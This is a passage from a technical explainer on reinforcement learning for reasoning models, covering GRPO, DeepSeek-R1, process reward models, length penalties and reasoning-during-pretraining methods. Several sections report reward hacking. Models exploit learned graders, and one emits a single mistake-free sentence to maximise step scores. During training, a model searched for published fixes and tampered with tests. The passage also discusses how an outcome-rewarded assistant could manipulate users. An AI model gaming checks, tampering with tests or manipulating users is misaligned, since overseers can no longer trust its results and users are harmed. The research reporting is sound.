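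$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}, \qquad D_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)} - 1$$

- 𝔼 is the average over questions and sampled groups.
- π_θ is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives to the response.
- π_old is the probability that the model gave to the response when it wrote it.
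- ρ is the ratio of those two probabilities, so it shows how far training has already moved the response.
- "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range.
- π_ref is the probability under a reference model, normally the starting model.
- *D* estimates the KL divergence from the reference model, and β sets how much this drift costs.

Many implementations compute the ratio separately for each token and average the results.

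Clipping matters because trainers make several updates from one set of samples. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time, split them into 16 portions and updated the model once on each. At the first update every ratio is 1, but by the sixteenth the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a response with a positive advantage contains a token that the model wrote with probability 0.10. On this batch, the objective stops rising once that probability reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, the objective stops rising once the probability falls to 0.08.

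DeepSeek used a much looser clipping limit in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. It set ε to 10, so clipping acted only on probability ratios above 11. Clipping never acted on falling probabilities, because the lower limit was −9 and a ratio can't be negative. Guo and colleagues report that low values of ε cut off the gradient for many tokens, while high values can make training unstable.

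In training R1-Zero, DeepSeek set β, the weight of the drift penalty, to just 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 updates. The penalty therefore slowed the model's drift but set no fixed limit on how far it could move from its starting point.

GRPO uses the same clipping as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the earlier standard method. PPO also trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the eventual reward from each unfinished response. The reward is hard to predict when the model writing the response may later retract what it has written. In a test in Guo and colleagues' supplement, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on mathematics at a common default setting, but nearly matched it after tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer computing resources, not that it gives better results.

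### A group of eight answers

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} = 0.433$$

Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The table shows how these values change with the number of correct answers.

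| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The formula gives 0/0, which implementations avoid by adding a small number to the denominator or by skipping the group.

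Larger groups are more likely to include a correct answer. At a success rate of 1%, every answer in a group of 16 is wrong 85% of the time, compared with 28% for a group of 128, but the larger group takes eight times as much compute to sample.

A run can also earn no reward for a simpler reason, such as an answer extractor that misses correct answers in the text. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) advises checking the extractor, the format reward and the variation within groups when rewards stay at zero.

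*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to find correct answers faster by training twice from the same base model. In the second run, the current model writes 15 of the 16 responses to each question by itself. In the remaining response, the model from the first run replaces tokens to which it assigns a much lower probability than the current model does. The trainer uses this response only if its answer is right, and stops the replacements after 60 updates. The method reached higher accuracy in fewer updates than ordinary RLVR on two Qwen models, although the first run requires additional compute.

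### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

In its 2024 announcement of o1, OpenAI credited reinforcement learning for the model's reasoning and reported that its accuracy on AIME competition problems rose smoothly with more computation, both in training and at test time. On the 2024 problems, GPT-4o averaged 12%, while o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

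The announcement doesn't specify the algorithm, reward or training data. It doesn't say whether the reward depended only on final answers, or whether o1 and GPT-4o started from the same base model. The 62-point gap between them therefore can't show how much reinforcement learning added.

OpenAI also hid o1's raw traces and showed users a model-written summary. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and keeping the option of monitoring the traces. *o1 a technical primer* infers that o1 searches for solutions within its written reasoning rather than through a separate search algorithm, but acknowledges that outsiders don't know exactly how o1 works.

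### R1-Zero: no example traces

DeepSeek published much more about its method. It built R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It applied reinforcement learning directly to this model, without supervised fine-tuning, because Guo and colleagues suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored.

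The prompt described an assistant that reasons first and then answers, with tags around each part. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for using the tags. DeepSeek's training questions for reasoning included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. Each update used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, so the 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million responses.

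R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. The average human competitor scored 37.8%. The prompt already asked for reasoning, so 15.6% is roughly what prompting achieved before training. A better prompt might have raised that figure, but the gap to 77.9% is large. DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model through more conventional post-training, scored 39.2%. Voting alone, with 64 samples, raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

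Most of the improvement came on difficult problems. Accuracy on the hardest of the MATH benchmark's five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90–95% early in training.

R1-Zero's responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not favor length. After 8,200 updates, the researchers raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and average length both jumped, apparently because the old limit had been too low.

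The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. Partway through solving one equation, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again. Counts of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold during training. These appear to be raw counts, so longer responses would have raised them even if the model reflected no more often per token. "Wait" became common only after about 8,000 updates, close to when the limit doubled.

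R1-Zero's post-training used no example traces, but its base model had seen many in pretraining. According to the supplement, the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek ran similar training on Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen2-Math-7B's instruction-tuned version. This makes it unlikely that the method depends on traces copied from o1, though the model could still have learned from ordinary worked solutions.

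The method can fail if the base model is too weak. In early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion weights, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As responses grew longer, the models repeated themselves. DeepSeek recommends larger models for this reason, but the Qwen model had only 7 billion weights and did improve. Both a model's size and what it learned in pretraining therefore seem to matter.

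### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was much less useful outside mathematics and programming. It sometimes mixed languages within a trace, and it followed instructions poorly. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. **Initial fine-tuning.** R1-Zero wrote traces for thousands of questions, and the researchers kept readable ones with right answers. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on them.
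2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verifiers stayed, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. **Broader fine-tuning.** The model from stage 2 wrote new traces, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 with correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on all of them. These are the same 800,000 examples that taught R1's smaller students.
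4. **Final reinforcement learning.** Training combined checkable questions with general requests, whose responses were scored by models for helpfulness and safety.

The table shows the percentage scores after each stage. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares responses to open-ended requests with another model's.

| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) |
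|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The final model was only two points better than R1-Zero on AIME. It was worse on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics competition (78.8% against 88.1%). The extra stages mainly made the model better at programming and general requests. Reinforcement learning on final answers had already produced nearly all of its skill in competition mathematics.

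DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero, creating the fine-tuning data and training R1 cost $294,000 in total, excluding the base model's pretraining and assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Training smaller models to copy R1 worked much better than applying reinforcement learning to them directly. Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on R1's data, compared with 47.0% after more than 10,000 reinforcement learning updates.

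### Tasks without a checkable answer

No program can check whether a story is good, so for general requests DeepSeek trained a reward model on pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. But a model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is a form of reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designers did not intend). In one of DeepSeek's runs, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming competitions fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage.

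Some answers are harder to check than mathematics but easier to check than creative writing. A language model can compare a short answer with a reference even when the wording differs, and Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek found this method fairly resistant to reward hacking when answers were a phrase or a sentence long. It works less well for long or open-ended text, where there may be no single correct answer. For tasks without a reliable reward, they relied on supervised examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of updates.

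### MAI-Thinking-1: a recipe from 2026

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes a similar approach in detail. The model has about a trillion weights and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Before reinforcement learning, its base model trained on 30 trillion tokens from web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news, followed by 3.55 trillion tokens of "mid-training" with more emphasis on science, mathematics and code.

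Microsoft AI added no text generated by language models to its pretraining data and tried to remove any that its sources contained. The company says the model had seen no reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. The books and papers in the pretraining data must still have included many worked solutions, but the data was less contaminated than R1-Zero's, which included answers from OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning began with R1-Zero's prompt, and the finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 75% for R1.

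The researchers trained three specialist models, one for science and competitive programming, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. They then fine-tuned a single model on traces from all three and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning.

Their version of GRPO has no drift penalty and samples up to 128 responses per question. To save computation, the trainer first samples 16 and drops the question if fewer than 5% or more than 80% are right. Otherwise, it samples the rest and keeps the question only if between 10% and 80% of all 128 are right. A question that the model solves 1% of the time therefore almost never contributes to training, even though 128 attempts would usually include a success.

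### Keeping responses varied

Reinforcement learning can make a model favor its usual approach so strongly that its responses become nearly identical. The responses in a group are then all right or all wrong, and learning stops. Researchers track this by measuring entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability over many tokens and low when it almost always picks the same one. Verma describes a small search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30.

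Clipping can contribute to this. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only 1.2% before its gradient disappears, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Rare tokens that lead to good results therefore become more probable only slowly. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and keeps the lower limit at 0.8.

Microsoft AI keeps the lower limit on the ratio at 0.4 and automatically adjusts the upper limit between 2.5 and 5. After each update, the upper limit rises by 0.25 if entropy is below a target and falls by 0.25 if entropy is above it. In the researchers' tests, this worked better than adding an entropy bonus to the objective. A fixed upper limit needed careful tuning, because entropy collapsed if the limit was too low and exploded if it was too high.

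In Microsoft AI's runs, small numerical differences between the software that wrote responses and the software that trained on them sometimes caused a run to collapse. After a collapse, the company fine-tuned a fresh copy of the mid-trained model on about a million traces from the run and resumed reinforcement learning. Traces from several strong versions of the model worked better than traces from the last version alone, possibly because they were more diverse. Including traces with wrong answers made little difference.

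### When the verifier is wrong

The update depends on the reward the verifier assigns, even when that reward is wrong. Suppose the reference answer to a question is wrong and two of eight responses match it. Those two get an advantage of 1.73, while any correct responses among the other six get −0.58.

Microsoft AI looked for such errors among questions where its strongest solver's answers rarely matched the reference answer. It gave a judge model the solver's most common answer and the reference answer in random order, and dropped the question if the judge preferred the solver's answer. This check could also remove a correct but difficult question if the judge and the solver made the same mistake.

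A model can earn rewards on multiple-choice questions through lucky guesses, so Microsoft AI also rewrote most of them, along with proofs, as questions with a specific answer to find. It ran each conversion three times and discarded the question if the results disagreed.

Test cases for code are harder to pass by guessing, but a model with access to a computer can cheat in other ways. Microsoft AI found that, on software engineering tasks taken from public repositories, its model sometimes searched the internet for the published fix, looked for it in the repository's history, or tampered with the tests. The researchers restricted network access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading. A model could still alter the testing software, so they also used language models to monitor its behaviour and reviewed flagged cases by hand.

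## Rewarding the steps and the length of a trace

Even a perfect verifier gives only one number for a whole response. If a trace contains 30 sound steps and a slip in the last line, reinforcement learning on the final answer makes all 31 steps less likely. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Over many responses, the penalties on sound steps partly average out because good steps appear more often in successful traces, but this takes a lot of sampling.

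A process reward model is meant to solve it by scoring every step. It is usually a language model that reads the question and the solution so far, and gives the latest step a score *r* between 0 and 1. For a solution with *K* steps, its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big]$$

where the label *y* is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right. The hard part of building a process reward model is getting the labels.

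### Labelling a solution with one mistake

Suppose a school buys 6 boxes of 20 pencils, gives 15 pencils to each of 4 classes and shares the rest equally among 10 teachers. Each teacher gets 6 pencils, but a model makes a mistake in step 3 and answers 8.

| Step | Human mark | Continuations that reach 6 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 × 20 = 120 pencils in total | Right | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
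| 2. 4 × 15 = 60 for the classes | Right | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 3. 120 − 60 = 80 left | Wrong | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 4. 80 ÷ 10 = 8 | Wrong | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Each teacher gets 8 | Wrong | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The human marks follow the rule in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). Annotators looked for the first major mistake, and every step from that point on counted as wrong. Step 4 is therefore marked wrong even though its division is correct. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for step verifiers, has a similar rule.

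The other columns show labels from a cheaper method, described in *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). A model finishes the solution eight times from each step, and a program checks the answers. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does. In this invented example, one continuation from step 3 redid the subtraction and reached the right answer, so step 3 has a hard label of 1 and step 4 is the first step marked wrong.

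Suppose the trained reward model then scores the five steps 0.98, 0.95, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. A program can rank whole solutions by their lowest step score (here 0.10) or by the product of their step scores (about 0.003). In reinforcement learning, each step can receive its own reward, so training can encourage steps 1 and 2 and discourage step 3.

Adding up the scores is risky. The sum here is 2.38, and two more true but pointless steps at 0.98 would raise it to 4.34. A correct solution with three steps at 0.95 gets only 2.85. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a related failure in real training, where a model trained on summed rewards learned to write more thinking steps and avoid the solution steps that might be wrong. It recommends using the minimum score instead.

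### The comparisons of 2022 and 2023

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, using a base model with 70 billion weights. They measured the share of problems with wrong final answers and the "trace error" rate, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contained a mistake. Each method chose among 96 sampled solutions, either by a vote or with a reward model. The table gives both error rates as percentages.

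| Training | How it chose the answer | Wrong answers | Trace errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (five worked examples in the prompt) | Vote | 41.5 | – |
| STaR-style training on final answers | Vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| STaR-style training on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
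| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on step scores | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Either kind of training nearly halved the error rate of prompting. Training on final answers produced almost as many correct answers as imitation, but more of them came from bad reasoning. In one example, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly found that someone uses 12 face masks in two days.

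The two kinds of reward model did about equally well. The trace errors come from only 200 problems per method, and raters often disagreed, so the differences among the last four rows mean little. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to judge steps. It agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with labels based on the final answer, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

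Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for step labels on the harder MATH benchmark. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions. The process reward model picked a correct solution from 1,860 samples for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. This experiment tested the ranking of finished solutions, not whether step scores are a good signal for training the model that writes them.

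Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Mistral-7B model that had already been fine-tuned on mathematics. Step scores from a reward model trained on automatic labels raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome reward model, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Both rewards came from learned models, so the experiment does not show whether step scores work better than rewards from a program that checks the answer.

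### What automatic labels measure

A continuation shows whether a model can still reach the right answer, but this doesn't always match whether the step is correct, because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may make a mistake after a correct step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for Alibaba's Qwen models in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*.

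They trained reward models on three kinds of label and tested each model in two ways. In the first test, the model had to find the first wrong step in a solution, if there was one. The F1 score for this test is high only if the model does well on both solutions with errors and solutions without them. In the second, the model chose one of eight solutions, and they measured how often the chosen solution had the right answer.

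| Source of the labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Choosing among eight (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| No reward model, majority vote | – | – | 66.2 |

Scorers trained on human labels were best at finding errors, with under a third of the data, but worst at choosing answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that the test of choosing answers also rewards a scorer for accepting right answers with flawed reasoning. Many existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the final answer, which suggests that they were partly judging outcomes. Gains in choosing answers, including those from 2023, are therefore weak evidence that a model can check reasoning.

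The judge and the continuations agreed on where the error was in about 40% of the solutions. A model trained on only those solutions found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

### DeepSeek's verdict and the evidence since

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for leaving process rewards out. Single steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. The third reason is that the policy learns to exploit a learned grader, and retraining the grader takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek found these graders useful for reranking answers and guiding search, but not worth the overhead in large-scale reinforcement learning. It added that its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

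Step verifiers have since improved, and many now write out an analysis before judging. Those in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) do this and identify the first wrong step. *StepWiser* (2025) trains such a judge on step labels derived from checked final answers. Training on outcomes has also produced good step verifiers without any step labels. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that R1 and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, judged steps better than models trained specifically to judge them.

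In the clearest test of step scores as a training signal, the model raised its reward without learning to solve the problems. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on AIME problems, using only the scores of a process reward model. With a Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, released by Zhang and colleagues, the reward reached its maximum within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which scored well because it contains no mistake.

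The Skywork run shows why passive tests can miss such weaknesses. Rephrasing ordinary solutions barely changed the scores that a larger Skywork reward model gave them, but rephrasing the trained model's solutions lowered their average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's solutions averaged 0.246, so 43% of the gain from training came from wording alone.

This set-up was harsh because the reward didn't check answers, and a model this small can solve very few AIME problems, so it had little chance of earning reward without exploiting flaws in the reward model. The study also used reward models that only give a number, and verifiers that write an analysis first might do better. Still, adding an answer check doesn't guarantee stability. In *Stop Summation*, a run that combined an answer check with doubled step rewards collapsed after 365 updates.

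Recent work mostly treats step scores as a supplement. *VeriGate* (2026) says they improve credit assignment but are problematic as the main reward. PRIME, a method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), derives step rewards from outcome labels, so it needs no separate step labels, and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's new responses. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a step verifier for answers that draw on retrieved documents, and says most research still concentrates on formal reasoning. This evidence doesn't overturn DeepSeek's conclusion for problems whose answers a program can check.

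### Why traces grow

If the reward depends only on the answer, the model isn't penalised for extra tokens, and checking or trying another approach sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. Training therefore favours longer traces wherever they succeed more often. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. It used fewer than 7,000 on the easier problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, which was not trained this way, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Sampling GPT-4o 16 times and taking a vote used more tokens in total than R1 but barely helped, because the attempts could not build on each other.

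Some of the growth in trace length comes from the training formula. Many versions of GRPO average the loss over the tokens of each response, so they discourage each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. For example, a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets a weight of −0.00116 per token if it is 500 tokens long, and a tenth of that if it is 5,000 tokens long. Verma credits the work behind a variant called Dr. GRPO with finding and removing a bias that inflates length.

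Rewarding individual steps can make a trace longer or shorter. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that step rewards encourage wordy, empty steps. In *Stop Summation*, the trainer subtracted an average reward for every step, so solutions with more steps lost more, and the model eventually put everything into one enormous step.

### Penalties and budgets

The simplest way to shorten traces is to charge for them. If *L* is the length in thousands of tokens and λ is the price, the expected reward is

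$$p(L) - \lambda L$$

where *p*(*L*) is the chance of a right answer at that length. Another thousand tokens are worth writing only if they raise that chance by more than λ. At a price of 0.01, a model that is already right 99% of the time has almost nothing to gain from more checking, so the penalty saves tokens at little cost in accuracy.

On hard problems, the length penalty that reduces needless checking can also train a model to give up. A trace of 18,000 tokens incurs a penalty of 0.18, so if it succeeds less than 18% of the time, the model gets more reward by giving up immediately.

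GRPO can make this worse, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right, four with 1,000 tokens and four with 2,000. The rewards are 0.99 and 0.98, and the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers. Lowering λ doesn't change this, because λ cancels out. If all eight answers are wrong, the shorter ones get the same +1. Penalizing length only in correct answers fixes the second case but not the first.

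A token budget is a blunter penalty. During training, a response that hits the limit before giving its answer gets no reward, even if its reasoning is sound. This seems to have held R1-Zero back under its original limit. At test time, cutting traces off limits compute but also lowers accuracy, as the experiments with s1 showed. DeepSeek suggests that including the budget in training could make models use even fewer tokens on easy problems relative to hard ones, but it did not test this.

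### Is it safer to supervise the process?

Some researchers prefer process supervision for reasons other than accuracy. Uesato and colleagues argue that people can approve only steps they understand, so training on their judgements should favour understandable reasoning. Training on results alone may produce strategies that work but that nobody can follow.

Their other argument is about tampering, where a system earns reward by corrupting the feedback. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its merits, and later changes in the users don't affect its reward, training gives the assistant no incentive to cause those changes.

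Uesato and colleagues expect the choice between rewarding steps and rewarding final answers to matter more outside mathematics. In mathematics, a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer anyway, but a model that interacts with users may improve its measured result by manipulating them. However, process supervision requires people who understand the task well enough to judge the steps, even when the result is easy to measure. For example, an engineer can measure the power consumption of a chip layout without knowing how to design a better one.

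A model can also game a grader that scores its reasoning steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step grader brings back this weakness, which RLVR had removed for final answers, and proposes checking steps with programs instead. These checks are harder to game, but an irrelevant step can still pass if it has the right form.

The tampering argument also depends on how the labels and rewards are made. Labels from continuations are a form of outcome supervision, because they grade a step by the results it leads to. Adding later step scores to an earlier step's reward has a similar effect, because the earlier step's reward then rises with anything that improves later grades. Uesato and colleagues avoided this by treating every step as a separate episode and using human labels. Much of this safety benefit is therefore lost with the automatic labels that made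 process rewards affordable.

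## Learning to reason during pretraining

Verifiers and step graders need questions with known answers or steps that somebody can judge, and both are scarce compared with the trillions of tokens a model reads in pretraining. Ordinary text has no answer key, but each prediction can be checked against the next token. Proofs skip steps and news reports leave out motives, so a model that works out the missing reasoning should predict the rest of the text better. Several methods therefore have a model write thoughts about ordinary text before any training on questions and answers, and reward the thoughts that improve its predictions.

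### Quiet-STaR: a thought after every token

In Quiet-STaR, their 2024 extension of STaR, Zelikman and colleagues continued the pretraining of Mistral 7B, a base model, on technical web pages. Each training passage of 256 tokens goes through three steps:

1. The model writes short thoughts after every token of the passage. One pass through a transformer gives predictions for all positions at once, so each further pass can add one token to every thought. A thought can draw on the text before it and on its own earlier tokens, but not on the other thoughts.
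2. The model predicts the following text with and without the thought. A small added network decides how much weight the prediction with the thought gets. At first the thoughts are unhelpful, and a low weight limits the damage.
3. REINFORCE makes the helpful thoughts more likely.

The thought is a hidden variable, as in STaR, but its reward comes from the text that follows and not from an answer:

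$$r_i = \log p(\text{next tokens} \mid \text{text so far},\, z_i) - \log \bar p(\text{next tokens} \mid \text{text so far})$$

Here *p* is the mixed prediction with thought *z*ᵢ, and *p̄* is the average over all thoughts at the same position. The reward covers several upcoming tokens because the exact next word is often a matter of style. Zelikman and colleagues dropped negative rewards, which made training more stable but may have biased it.

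In one passage, the words "magnesium nitride can be" were followed by "formed by heating the metal". The model generated a thought that began to write out the equation of the reaction, which helped it predict the continuation. Most tokens don't need this kind of help, and the thoughts barely improved prediction on average, with the gains concentrated in the difficult tokens.

The table shows percentage accuracy on two benchmarks the model had not trained on. C4 is a more general collection of web text.

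| Benchmark | Mistral 7B | Quiet-STaR on technical pages | Quiet-STaR on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.9 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.3 | 47.2 | 42.6 |

Longer thoughts gave larger gains. However, these gains were for direct answers, and prompting raised GSM8K accuracy far more. With "Let's think step by step" and a majority vote over eight samples, the model without Quiet-STaR solved 40.6% of 128 GSM8K problems. Adding Quiet-STaR's hidden thoughts while the model wrote its visible steps raised this to 47.7%, or nine more problems.

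The method also takes a lot of compute. With two 12-token thoughts at each position, a 256-token passage requires 6,144 thought tokens. The trained model still has to write a thought before every token it produces, even where the next token is obvious, because it has no mechanism for choosing when to write one. Later methods produce much longer thoughts at far fewer positions.

### Rewarding a guess or a gain in probability

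*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes RPT, a method that turns next-token prediction into a question with a checkable answer. The model reasons about a passage and then predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, don't ask for a guess. They measure how much a thought *c* raises the log-probability of the real next token *x*, compared with a copy of the model that doesn't think:

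$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x \mid \text{text so far},\, c) - \log p_\phi(x \mid \text{text so far})$$

Suppose the text so far is "Electric force grows with charge" and the next token is "size". The copy gives "size" a probability of 0.2, and the model gives it 0.5 after a useful thought. The RLP reward is log 0.5 − log 0.2 = log 2.5, or about 0.92. Under RPT, the same thought earns 1 if the model then guesses "size" and 0 otherwise. If the model samples its guesses from its probabilities, the average reward is 0.5.

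| Probability without the thought | Probability with it | Average RPT reward | RLP reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.92 |

In the second row, a thought makes a surprising token ten times as likely. RPT almost never rewards this thought, while RLP rewards it more than any other in the table. In the third row, the token was already easy to predict, and RPT gives nearly full reward. *LoopRPT* (2026), which adapts RPT to models that run the same layers repeatedly, describes this as RPT's bottleneck, because the feedback is sparse and easy tokens dominate it.

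The copy in RLP follows the model with a delay. After each update, the copy's weights φ become 0.999φ + 0.001θ, where θ are the model's current weights. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would soon be too easy to beat, while a copy with no delay would push the reward toward zero.

But the copy has no effect on training under their own formulas. RLP samples 16 thoughts for the same token and subtracts their average reward from each. The copy's log-probability is the same for all 16, so it cancels. If two thoughts lead to probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, their rewards differ by 0.92 whatever the copy predicts. RLP therefore ranks thoughts by how probable they make the real text, much as Quiet-STaR does. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report average scores between 38.8 and 39.5 when they vary the copy's delay. Unless their code departs from the formulas, those differences are noise.

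### Models, data and baselines

Dong and colleagues began with a model that could already reason, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, not ordinary text, and used a smaller model to filter out positions where the next token was easy to predict. Each of the 1,000 training updates used 256 positions with eight traces per position, for a total of about two million traces over 256,000 positions.

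On the hardest tokens in held-out problems, the starting model was right 20.4% of the time when it predicted directly and 1.4% when it reasoned first. After RPT, it was right 23.8% of the time with reasoning. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

As RPT's main baseline, Dong and colleagues continued ordinary next-token training on the same problems, without matching RPT's computation. Accuracy on a set of reasoning questions fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, probably because the short human-written solutions trained the model out of writing long traces. That would fit the damage that Ren and colleagues saw from such solutions. The starting model is a fairer comparison, and RPT beat it by about five points.

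Hatamizadeh and colleagues started from base models, which makes RLP a better test of the proposal. A prompt asks the model to think briefly, in up to 2,048 tokens, about what should come next. To save computation, RLP picks one random token per document. The table compares training methods for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same collection of reasoning questions and gives average percentage scores on mathematics and science benchmarks.

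| Training | Tokens of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2 |
| Next-token prediction, equal data | 170 million | 35.0 |
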